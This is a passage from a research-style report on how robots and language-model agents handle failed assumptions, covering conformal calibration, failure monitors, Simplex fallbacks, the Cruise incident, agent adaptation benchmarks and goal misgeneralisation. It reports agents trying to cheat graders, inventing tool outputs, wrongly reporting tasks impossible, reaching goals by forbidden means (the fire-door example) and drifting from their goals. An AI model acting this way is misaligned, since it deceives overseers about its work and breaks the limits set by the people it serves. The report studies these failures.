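3. It discards every option with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.20.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Here two remain, so the robot asks the person to choose between them.

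The threshold comes from 400 example scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. For each one, the researchers compute a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option. For a target of 85%, ordinary conformal prediction sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st smallest, q̂, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. The robot then keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. This calibration matters because a language model's confidence can be badly wrong. If C(x) is the set of options that remain in situation x, and y is the right option, then

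P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the error rate the user accepts, 0.15 in this case. KnowNo uses a slightly more cautious threshold, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration examples. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right plan in at least 85% of new scenarios. This is an average, so the robot could do much worse on a rare type of request.

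In an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of tasks. Without help, the same language model was right 62% of the time. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, because it could not always physically carry out the plan it chose. KnowNo's guarantee of meeting the target assumes that the robot can carry out its plan and that the text describing the scene is accurate.

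A system can meet its target by asking for help very often. In a multi-step toy food sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, was still right 87% of the time on the kitchen planning task but needed help in 86% of cases.

### When the calibration no longer applies

KnowNo's guarantee covers scenarios drawn independently from the same distribution as the 400 examples. An unforeseen change can break this assumption without any visible sign, because the threshold and the confidence reported by the software stay the same.

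Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how far a change in conditions can lower the probability that conformal prediction guarantees. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the examples are independent and all come from the old conditions, the guaranteed probability falls by at most 2d − d². With d = 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes a guarantee of about 80%. With d = 0.5, it becomes 15%. However, d cannot be calculated in advance for an unforeseen change.

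In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a network on computer-generated images to judge a satellite's orientation, and calibrated it to give a range of orientations that would include the true one 90% of the time. The ranges did so on new computer-generated images. On photographs of a physical model, they included the true orientation only 9% to 15% of the time under a lamp that imitated direct sunlight, and 21% to 38% of the time under softer light. The simulator's inaccurate reflections and shadows were enough to invalidate the 90% figure.

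One remedy is to give recent examples more weight. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues' weighted method stayed near its 90% target during a long period when the ordinary method fell far below it. This suits gradual drift, but just after a sudden change there are no recent examples from the new conditions to weight more heavily.

Another remedy, *adaptive conformal prediction*, widens the range of predictions after each error and narrows it after each success. Lin and colleagues use it to predict collisions between racing cars. If δ is the target error rate, the method updates its working rate δₜ by the rule

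δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The long-run error rate approaches δ even if conditions change. But with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the proof needs 9,100 predictions to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target, and it promises almost nothing about the first hundred. The method also has to learn whether each prediction was right, and as Dolgov points out, a spacecraft in orbit has nobody to tell it.

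### How well current monitors detect failures

*SAFE* (2025) shows why robots need monitors: general-purpose robot policies that succeed on 80% to 90% of familiar tasks succeed on only 30% to 60% of unfamiliar ones. The SAFE monitor learns from successful and failed runs to recognise patterns inside the policy's network that indicate failure. On simulated tasks left out of its training, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

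Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested this monitor, SAFE, on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. SAFE scored 0.41, while a rule that called every run a failure scored 0.73. That rule would be useless in service and scored well only because more than half the runs failed, but SAFE's lower score shows how unreliable it had become. Adding runs with deliberate disturbances to its training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a second robot policy. The researchers note that performance may still fall under disturbances that the added runs do not represent, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

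Many monitors also raise the alarm late. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared five in simulation, with thresholds that flagged 5% of successful runs. The best monitor at the halfway point had caught 37% of failures, and the best at the end had caught 77%. Their own monitor had caught 19% by halfway and 64% by the end, but it could tell failures from successes about as well on tasks left out of training as on tasks included in it. Two monitors that looked for unusual images did much worse on the new tasks, probably because a new task looks unusual even when the robot is doing it well.

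### A verified controller in reserve

If monitors miss failures, it is safer to restrict what the system can do than to rely on it to detect conditions it cannot handle. *Runtime assurance* does this by checking a system's actions while it operates. Its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts: a high-performance controller that engineers have not fully verified, a simpler safety controller that they have fully verified, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the system is about to violate its safety limits.

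The switching rule depends on which states are *recoverable*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the safety controller can take over and keep the system within its limits from then on. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall 10 centimetres away has not hit it yet, but can no longer avoid it. The monitor therefore has to switch to the safety controller while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how far the system can move before the next check.

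At 2 metres per second, the parcel robot needs half a metre to stop on a dry floor. Its monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, so the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor should switch to the safety controller, which brakes, whenever an obstacle is less than 0.7 metres away. The robot will then stop in time even if the main controller steers it towards a wall, so designers can make the main controller as complicated as they like. Once the robot has recovered, the monitor can return control to the main controller.

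This protection also depends on assumptions about the environment. On the wet floor of the previous section, the robot needs 0.8 metres to stop, so a monitor that switches at 0.7 metres will act too late to keep it from hitting the wall. The proof that the safety controller works remains valid only for a dry floor. The monitor also needs accurate distance measurements. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the switching software run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can invalidate it.

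*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines that use large general-purpose AI models, because tests and proofs before deployment cannot cover everything such a machine will do. Simplex works best where a simple action is safe in most situations, as braking is for a delivery robot. It is less suited to a drone, which will fall if it switches off its motors.

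### Where a vehicle may drive and how it should stop

Developers of self-driving vehicles write down many of their assumptions as an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is approved to operate. It might include city streets with speed limits up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. If snow starts during a trip, the vehicle has to detect that it is leaving its domain and respond.

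When an autonomous vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip, the usual response is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Parking at the kerb is one example. If the steering fails, the best option may be to stop in the lane with the hazard lights on. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives, since another driver could still hit the stopped vehicle.

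An operational design domain can also omit a hazard. A flooded underpass, for example, might satisfy every condition for speed, light and weather.

### When help and fallback fail together

Many systems stop and wait for a person when they are unsure. Whether this works for a whole fleet depends on how many vehicles need help at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each of which asks for help once every ten hours, and an operator takes 2 minutes to answer. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which is 200 minutes of work, enough to keep about 3.3 operators constantly busy. The company might employ ten to be safe.

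Suppose something affects the whole city, as the San Francisco blackout did, and each of the 1,000 vehicles needs help six times an hour. The fleet then makes 6,000 requests an hour, which take 12,000 minutes to answer and require 200 operators. The company's ten operators can answer only 300. If every vehicle stops until an operator answers, then needs help again after ten minutes of driving, only about 50 vehicles will be moving at any time.

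Stopping then adds to the problem. One car stopped in a lane is a nuisance, but 950 can block buses, ambulances and each other, and each blocked road is another unfamiliar situation that may lead to more requests for help. The event may also disrupt the mobile network that carries those requests. A company that bases its staffing on an average day assumes that vehicles get into difficulty independently, which is false when their shared environment changes. More operators would help, as would vehicles that can handle common disruptions alone, or an instruction to stay off the roads before they get stuck.

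### The Cruise collision

The right way for a vehicle to stop depends on what has happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi hit her and stopped, but misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

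Pulling over was dangerous here because the car dragged the woman it had hit. After a minor side collision it is often sensible, since it gets the car out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The fallback used the same mistaken picture of the scene as the rest of the driving software, so it could not protect anybody from those errors.

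California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the state did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". A car that has just hit something it cannot identify has good reason to stay where it is until a person has checked underneath, unless it has clear evidence that staying is more dangerous than moving, as it could be on a railway crossing.

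## What language-model agents do when their assumptions fail

Researchers can test how a software agent responds to a change by copying its environment, altering one thing in the copy and running the agent in both versions. Nobody can restage a street collision this way to see whether the car would have coped if one detail had been different.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues built AGNI, a system that makes such pairs automatically. It tests terminal agents, which are language models that operate a computer by typing commands. Each task consists of an instruction I, an environment E of files, programs and settings, and a grader G, a script that checks the result. The changed version keeps I and G but replaces E with E′.

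Suppose the instruction asks for a report in a folder called /workspace. The agent assumes that it can write to that folder, which is usually true, though the instruction doesn't say so. In E′ the folder is read-only, and the agent gets no hint of the change. The agent can still complete the task by restoring write access, but this is legitimate only if nobody restricted the folder on purpose.

A randomly chosen change would often make no difference or make the task impossible. AGNI avoids both problems by starting from successful runs. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every step.

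1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent will observe, which tools it can use, what the system permits and how the system responds to commands.
3. It proposes changes that each break one assumption. For each change it writes the new environment and an adapted solution.
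4. AGNI runs the old and the adapted solution in the new environment, and keeps the change only if the old one fails and the adapted one passes.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and every success must show the agent adapting to the change. AGNI discards the task if any attempt tries to cheat the grader.

Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs for testing from three collections of terminal tasks. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the changes as at least recognisable from real computer systems.

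### How far success falls

Seven models made five attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in the original environment and then in the changed one.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
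| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The *adaptation gap* is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate in the changed one. It averages about 31, 26 and 16 percentage points for the three collections. AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a working solution, so the gap measures the effect of harmful changes, not how often they occur. If one task in a hundred met such a change, a gap of 31 points would lower an agent's overall success rate by only about 0.3 points.

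Models' scores on the original tasks roughly predict how well they adapt to changed environments. The three models that did worst on the original tasks also did worst on the changed ones. Among the better models, though, the order can reverse. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments but scored more than 12 points below both in the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B similarly beat Grok-4.20 in the original environments but scored below it in the changed ones.

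A small gap can also be misleading. GPT-OSS-120B's gap on Terminal-Bench 2 is only about 15 points, but that is more than half of the 28 points it could lose. The test may also favour GPT-5.5 a little, because AGNI kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, but the changes also target GPT-5.5's own assumptions. The changes mattered to the other models too, since the agent used the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of runs on changed tasks.

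### Recognising, diagnosing and revising

To find where agents go wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on Endless Terminals. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies the new condition well enough to act on it, and *revises* its strategy when it gets past the obstacle by a different method. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached each stage.

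| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Completed the task | 74.5 | 35.5 |

The two models detected problems about equally often. GPT-5.5 then nearly always identified what was wrong, while Grok-4.20 often didn't. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

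Two runs of GPT-5.4-mini show that the same model can adapt to a change in one run and fail to adapt in another. The agent had to start a server in the background. Its usual method relied on nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes, but AGNI had blocked it. In one run the agent read the error log, saw that nohup was the obstacle, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. In the other it kept trying new launch commands that all contained nohup, and it failed every test.

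Agents that revise their strategy seem to do better when they diagnose the problem first. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because environmental changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix. The judge also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although its instructions required visible evidence for each stage.

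### Errors that look like normal results

A failed assumption is much harder to recognize when it produces no error. In another AGNI task, the agent had to count the lines in some log files that contained the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The changed environment stored the same text in a different encoding, with an extra byte between letters, so the usual search found no matches and produced no error. GPT-5.4-mini treated the result as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and got the right counts. In one run, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words were absent.

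*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty. The researchers built 270 simulated tools, such as flight booking and currency conversion, and 400 tasks that each need a chain of them. They ran each task once with working tools and once with each of four faults. A fault either produced an error message or silently returned a wrong result, and it either disappeared on a second try or was permanent. The silent errors, such as a city temperature of −50°C or an order updated before it was created, were meant to be obvious to a careful reader.

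Nine models took the test, both with ordinary instructions and with a warning that tools might fail and that results needed checking. The table gives success rates for two of them.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
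| Silent error, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent error, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With working tools and ordinary instructions, Claude succeeded in 77% of tasks and Gemini in 71%. A silent error that one repeated call would have fixed therefore lowered each model's success rate by more than 60 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from a fault by retrying, switching tools, or stopping when nothing else could work. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of temporary faults that came with an error message and 28% of those that didn't.

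AGNI's results suggest that agents are weakest at diagnosing a change, while these results suggest that they are weakest at recognizing that one has occurred. The two findings are compatible because AGNI's changes often produce an error message or a visibly odd result, which makes them easier to notice.

In both studies, the models' rankings shifted when conditions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the nine models when the tools worked, but with ordinary instructions it averaged only 22% across the four faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate was 7 points lower when the tools worked, but it averaged 31% across the faults.

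### Trying again or changing course

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can judge when to retry a failed tool call and when to look for another tool.

The agent works in a simulated computer system with 28 tools whose names are random codes, so it has to find out by trial what each one does. It gets five tasks in a row and up to 100 actions for each. The setup has three optional difficulties. *Mapping drift* reassigns the names of seven tools between one task and the next. Random failures make 15% of valid calls time out, and time limits give the agent ten actions to finish certain sequences after starting them.

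Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a call immediately after 72% of random timeouts. The small model GPT-OSS-20B never did, so it tended to abandon correct beliefs about its tools. With all three difficulties active, a call could fail because of either a timeout or a new name, and GPT-5.4 eventually retried 44% of failed calls, down from 59%.

Some agents made the opposite mistake and kept calling tools by names that no longer worked. Under drift, Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.7 such calls per task. In one case, it had been using a tool to search for files when that tool's name moved to a different tool. It then received empty results and kept trying new search patterns, as though the file were just hard to find.

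The strongest agents recovered from drift, but inefficiently. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode both with and without drift, so its adaptation gap was zero. However, its average number of actions per episode rose from 116 to 194 with drift, which increased its regret.

Toh and colleagues point out a more efficient method, which they call cycle tracing. The agent uses each unexpected result to work out which name to try next. Suppose that name A used to read files, B listed users and C tested the network. After an update, the agent calls A to read a file, but A tests the network instead. C used to do that, so C must now do something else, and the agent tries it. C lists users, which B used to do, so the agent tries B, and B reads the file.

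With seven names in the ring, this takes at most six extra calls if the agent already knows all the tools. The expected number is 4.25 extra calls per task, since some tasks need none of the tools that moved. In practice, drift added about 19 actions per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Claude Sonnet 5. After a surprise, Gemini tried the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, close to the 10.8% expected from random choice.

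Part of the reason is that neither agent had discovered all 28 tools before the names first moved, so some chains were incomplete. Real software updates also seldom rearrange names in a ring, so the result is better evidence of how agents reason from what they know than of how they would cope with an ordinary update.

### Several changes at once

AGNI breaks one assumption at a time, and Singh and colleagues caution that their results don't establish reliable adaptation to several changes, in very long tasks or in open-ended use. Evidence from combined changes suggests this caution is justified. In the scrambled-tools test, Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes with drift alone, all 20 with random failures alone and 14 with time limits alone, but none with all three together. If the difficulties had acted independently, it should have completed about 14.

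Across all 15 models, the average completion rate was 93% with ordinary tool names, but 3% when the names were scrambled and every difficulty was active. Scrambling the names alone lowered the average to 32%, because many models could not work out what the tools did, so most of the drop was unrelated to environmental change. The measure is also strict, since an episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks. In the hardest setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved an average of 4.05 of the five tasks but completed only a quarter of its episodes.

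*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines even more kinds of disturbance in a square-grid puzzle. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Special tiles follow hidden rules, and hazards spread. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. The agent is moved to a different place every 50 steps, and after 100 steps its movements and sensors become less dependable or use more energy. The table gives the percentage of 50 games won at each grid size.

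| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size and that a weaker model can win more often when its strategy suits the conditions. But with 50 games, a true success rate of 40% can easily produce a result anywhere from 26% to 54%, so chance could explain most of these reversals. The reversals in AGNI and *When Tools Fail* are more convincing because they are based on several hundred runs per model.

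The main test also has no matching set of games without disturbances, so it can't be used to calculate an adaptation gap. The researchers tested disturbances separately, but ran only five games per setting, which is too few to be sure of the results. Some disturbances appeared to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the puzzle moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the map.

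The agents' strategies differed more clearly than their success rates. GPT-5 mini spent many of its first steps scanning its surroundings, and the games it won were short. Qwen3 used much of its energy early by interacting with tiles with unknown effects, and it won one of 150 games.

### Information, warnings and longer reasoning

An agent that knows what has changed does much better. Singh and colleagues told agents what had changed, but not how to deal with it, by adding a sentence to the instruction. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. An agent with this information can plan around the change from the start, so the result doesn't measure adaptation. But it suggests that telling agents about changes to the systems they use is an easy and useful precaution.

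When nobody knows about a change, a general warning is the next best option. The warning in *When Tools Fail* raised success for every model, and it also helped when the right response was to stop. On tasks with no alternative tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly handled permanent, explicit faults 9% of the time without the warning and 60% with it.

Advice can also make an agent less likely to succeed. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder that it could take another turn or a list of unfinished steps with advice that ended "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." The advice lowered the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, from 66% to 57%. In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded with the neutral reminder but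 failed with the advice, the obstacle was a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. The agent treated the limit as permanent, made no further calls and reported that it could not finish. A later version of the advice, which also told the agent what had happened, improved the same model's results.

Keeping notes helps in a similar way. Toh and colleagues gave four models a memory for what they had learned about each tool. With all difficulties active, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 20% to 50%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more calls to outdated names under drift with the memory, presumably because it did not always correct its notes.

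The benefit of longer reasoning varies. On AGNI's Endless Terminals tasks, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success in changed environments from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44 to 33 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost 4 points at high effort. With scrambled tools and drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort, mostly because it no longer gave up early. Claude Sonnet 5 also completed more episodes and wasted fewer calls, but it was no more likely to follow the cheaper chain.

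### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can narrow the gap. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for completing terminal tasks. Some versions trained only on ordinary tasks. Others trained on a set of the same size in which half the tasks were changed tasks from AGNI. The table gives success rates on new tasks from Endless Terminals.

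| Training | Original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Half changed, paired with their originals | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary training raised the model's scores on both original and changed tasks, and widened the gap between them. The model was proportionally no more fragile, since it solved about a fifth as many changed tasks as original ones both before and after training. Training on changed environments raised that proportion to about half, with almost no loss of performance on the original tasks. This agrees with the OpenAgent results, in which training with altered tools recovered much of the performance lost to similar alterations.

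The improvement carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, which has harder tasks. Success on its changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that AGNI tends to produce.

A model trained with another method, ECHO, scored 26.3% on changed tasks without having trained on any. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display after each command. This one comparison isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with Richens and Everitt's argument that an agent needs a good model of its environment to cope with many changes.

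The researchers then asked the agent to label the purpose of every action as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this request to the trained model's prompt raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%. Rewarding the labels directly was less useful. One such reward was for trying new fixes after labelling a step as diagnosis or revision. The agent learned to use one of those labels after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but it did not get better at diagnosis. Its success fell to 25.1%, and the share of its commands that failed more than doubled.

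### Newer models

The models in these studies are older than GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models recover from faults only slightly better than smaller ones. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 18 more points of ordinary success and 5 more points of recovery. But those six models came from several companies and differed in more than size. The newest models also differ from older ones in training.

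Simple recovery now seems easy for language-model agents. In Gupta's later GitLab tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case with a known outcome without any advice. In an earlier experiment, the original advice made GPT-6.1 Sol do worse in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none.

Unannounced changes to hidden rules remain harder. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes a series of decisions in areas such as finance or healthcare and must test cases of its own to learn which factors matter. Partway through, one relevant factor is replaced and another reverses its effect. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. Removing these changes raised the average score of eight models by 6.2 points, and letting agents keep a record of past cases raised it by 9.4. GPT-6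 Sol's score barely changed when the rules stayed fixed, so its main difficulty was learning the rules initially.

Agents that control robots show the largest improvement. *LEAF* (2026) tests the related skill of noticing and repairing their own failures, though the environment itself doesn't change. GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of 120 tasks on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.5% and 82.5%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 80% of the tasks. Astra made and corrected an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes.

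Language-model agents still struggle to diagnose failures. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6-Astra can detect that a task is unfinished without identifying which physical condition is unmet, and its corrections then make no progress. When it did recover, it had usually changed its strategy. For example, it approached a pair of glasses from the side after other attempts to fold them had failed. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), agents look for hidden faults in neural networks, where several faults can mask one another. GPT-6.2 Astra led by a wide margin, while Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models averaged between 28% and 38% of a full repair.

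An agent's performance can also depend on its harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of robot tasks through OpenAI's Codex and 22% through Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same tasks and time limits. Claude Opus 5.5 was affected far less, solving 26% and 25%, respectively. Swapping the harness counts as an environmental change if the environment includes everything outside the agent's decision-making.

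## Keeping the objective and its limits while the strategy changes

An agent that adapts well changes its method but keeps its objective, including the limits on how the objective may be reached. Singh and colleagues call this *task-consistent recovery*, in which the agent may use any new strategy as long as it completes the original task. Their system, AGNI, threw out any task in which an agent tried to cheat the grader, but agents in ordinary use have no such filter.

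Suppose the parcel robot finds its usual lift out of order. It can fail in three ways:

- *It loses competence.* It drives back and forth between the lift and the lobby until its battery runs out.
- *It competently pursues the wrong goal.* Every parcel it ever took to the fourth floor went to the room beside the lift. It takes the other lift and leaves the parcel in the room beside that one.
- *It reaches the right goal by forbidden means.* It delivers to the right room before noon, but props open a fire door to get there.

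Staff will soon notice a robot stuck in the lobby, but they may not notice the fire door, because the parcel arrived and the log shows a successful delivery.

Language-model agents can lose competence in a similar way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes agents on long tasks that are at first coherent but wrong, then loop, contradict themselves and invent tool outputs. It detects the transition by measuring how varied the agent's recent tool calls are (their entropy). The other two failures are harder to detect because the agent still looks capable.

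### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The standard example of competence at the wrong goal comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on software-generated levels, so the agents could not memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

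Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue a different objective. Their formal definition compares the probability of the agent's path τ if the agent is optimising some reward, p_agt(τ), with its probability if the agent follows an arbitrary policy that optimises nothing, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). "Goal" here describes only a pattern of behaviour, not what the agent wants.

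The training data did not distinguish "get the coin" from "move right", because both produced the same path and the same 10 points on every level. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 of them and it still learned the wrong goal. When two goals fit the data equally well, which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect learning to favour substitute goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback, and an agent can move right without recognising a coin.

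When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average, so even a weak signal was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. Training had to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, but it didn't need to include every coin position.

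Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Designers can't tell in advance how much variety a task requires, and they may not notice that the reward is ambiguous. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, since pursuing either would have earned the same reward in training.

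An agent can also treat a step towards the objective as the objective itself. In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn points, one agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although collecting the spare keys only wasted time.

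Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause outcomes that an incompetent one never would. That is plausible for very capable systems, but for a robot or an aircraft with ordinary abilities, incompetence can be just as deadly, as the X-15 crash showed.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

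The CoinRun agents were small networks that had to learn their objective from rewards. A language-model agent receives its objective in words, which removes much of the ambiguity. But its behaviour can still move away from the stated objective over a long task, which researchers call *goal drift*.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that stating the goal more forcefully nearly eliminated drift in one setting, but was not enough when an agent first worked towards an instrumental goal and then had to switch. They tested three explanations, one of which was how far back the original instruction was. If distance were the cause, padding should cause drift too, but agents drifted less when the whole first phase was replaced with one message that repeated a single token. When the researchers instead kept the user's messages from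 that phase and replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences, drift was higher. They conclude that drift comes mainly from the agent continuing patterns in the preceding text.

Newer models are better at resisting direct pressure to abandon a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models kept to this goal even under such pressure. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the stronger agents often continued the drift.

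This matters for any system in which one agent takes over another's work. A company might use a cheap model for routine steps and a better one for difficult steps, expecting the better model to correct any earlier errors. But if the better model treats the earlier agent's actions as a guide to what it should do, the errors will persist. Restating the original objective at each handover would be a sensible precaution, although the results on goal switching suggest that it won't always work.

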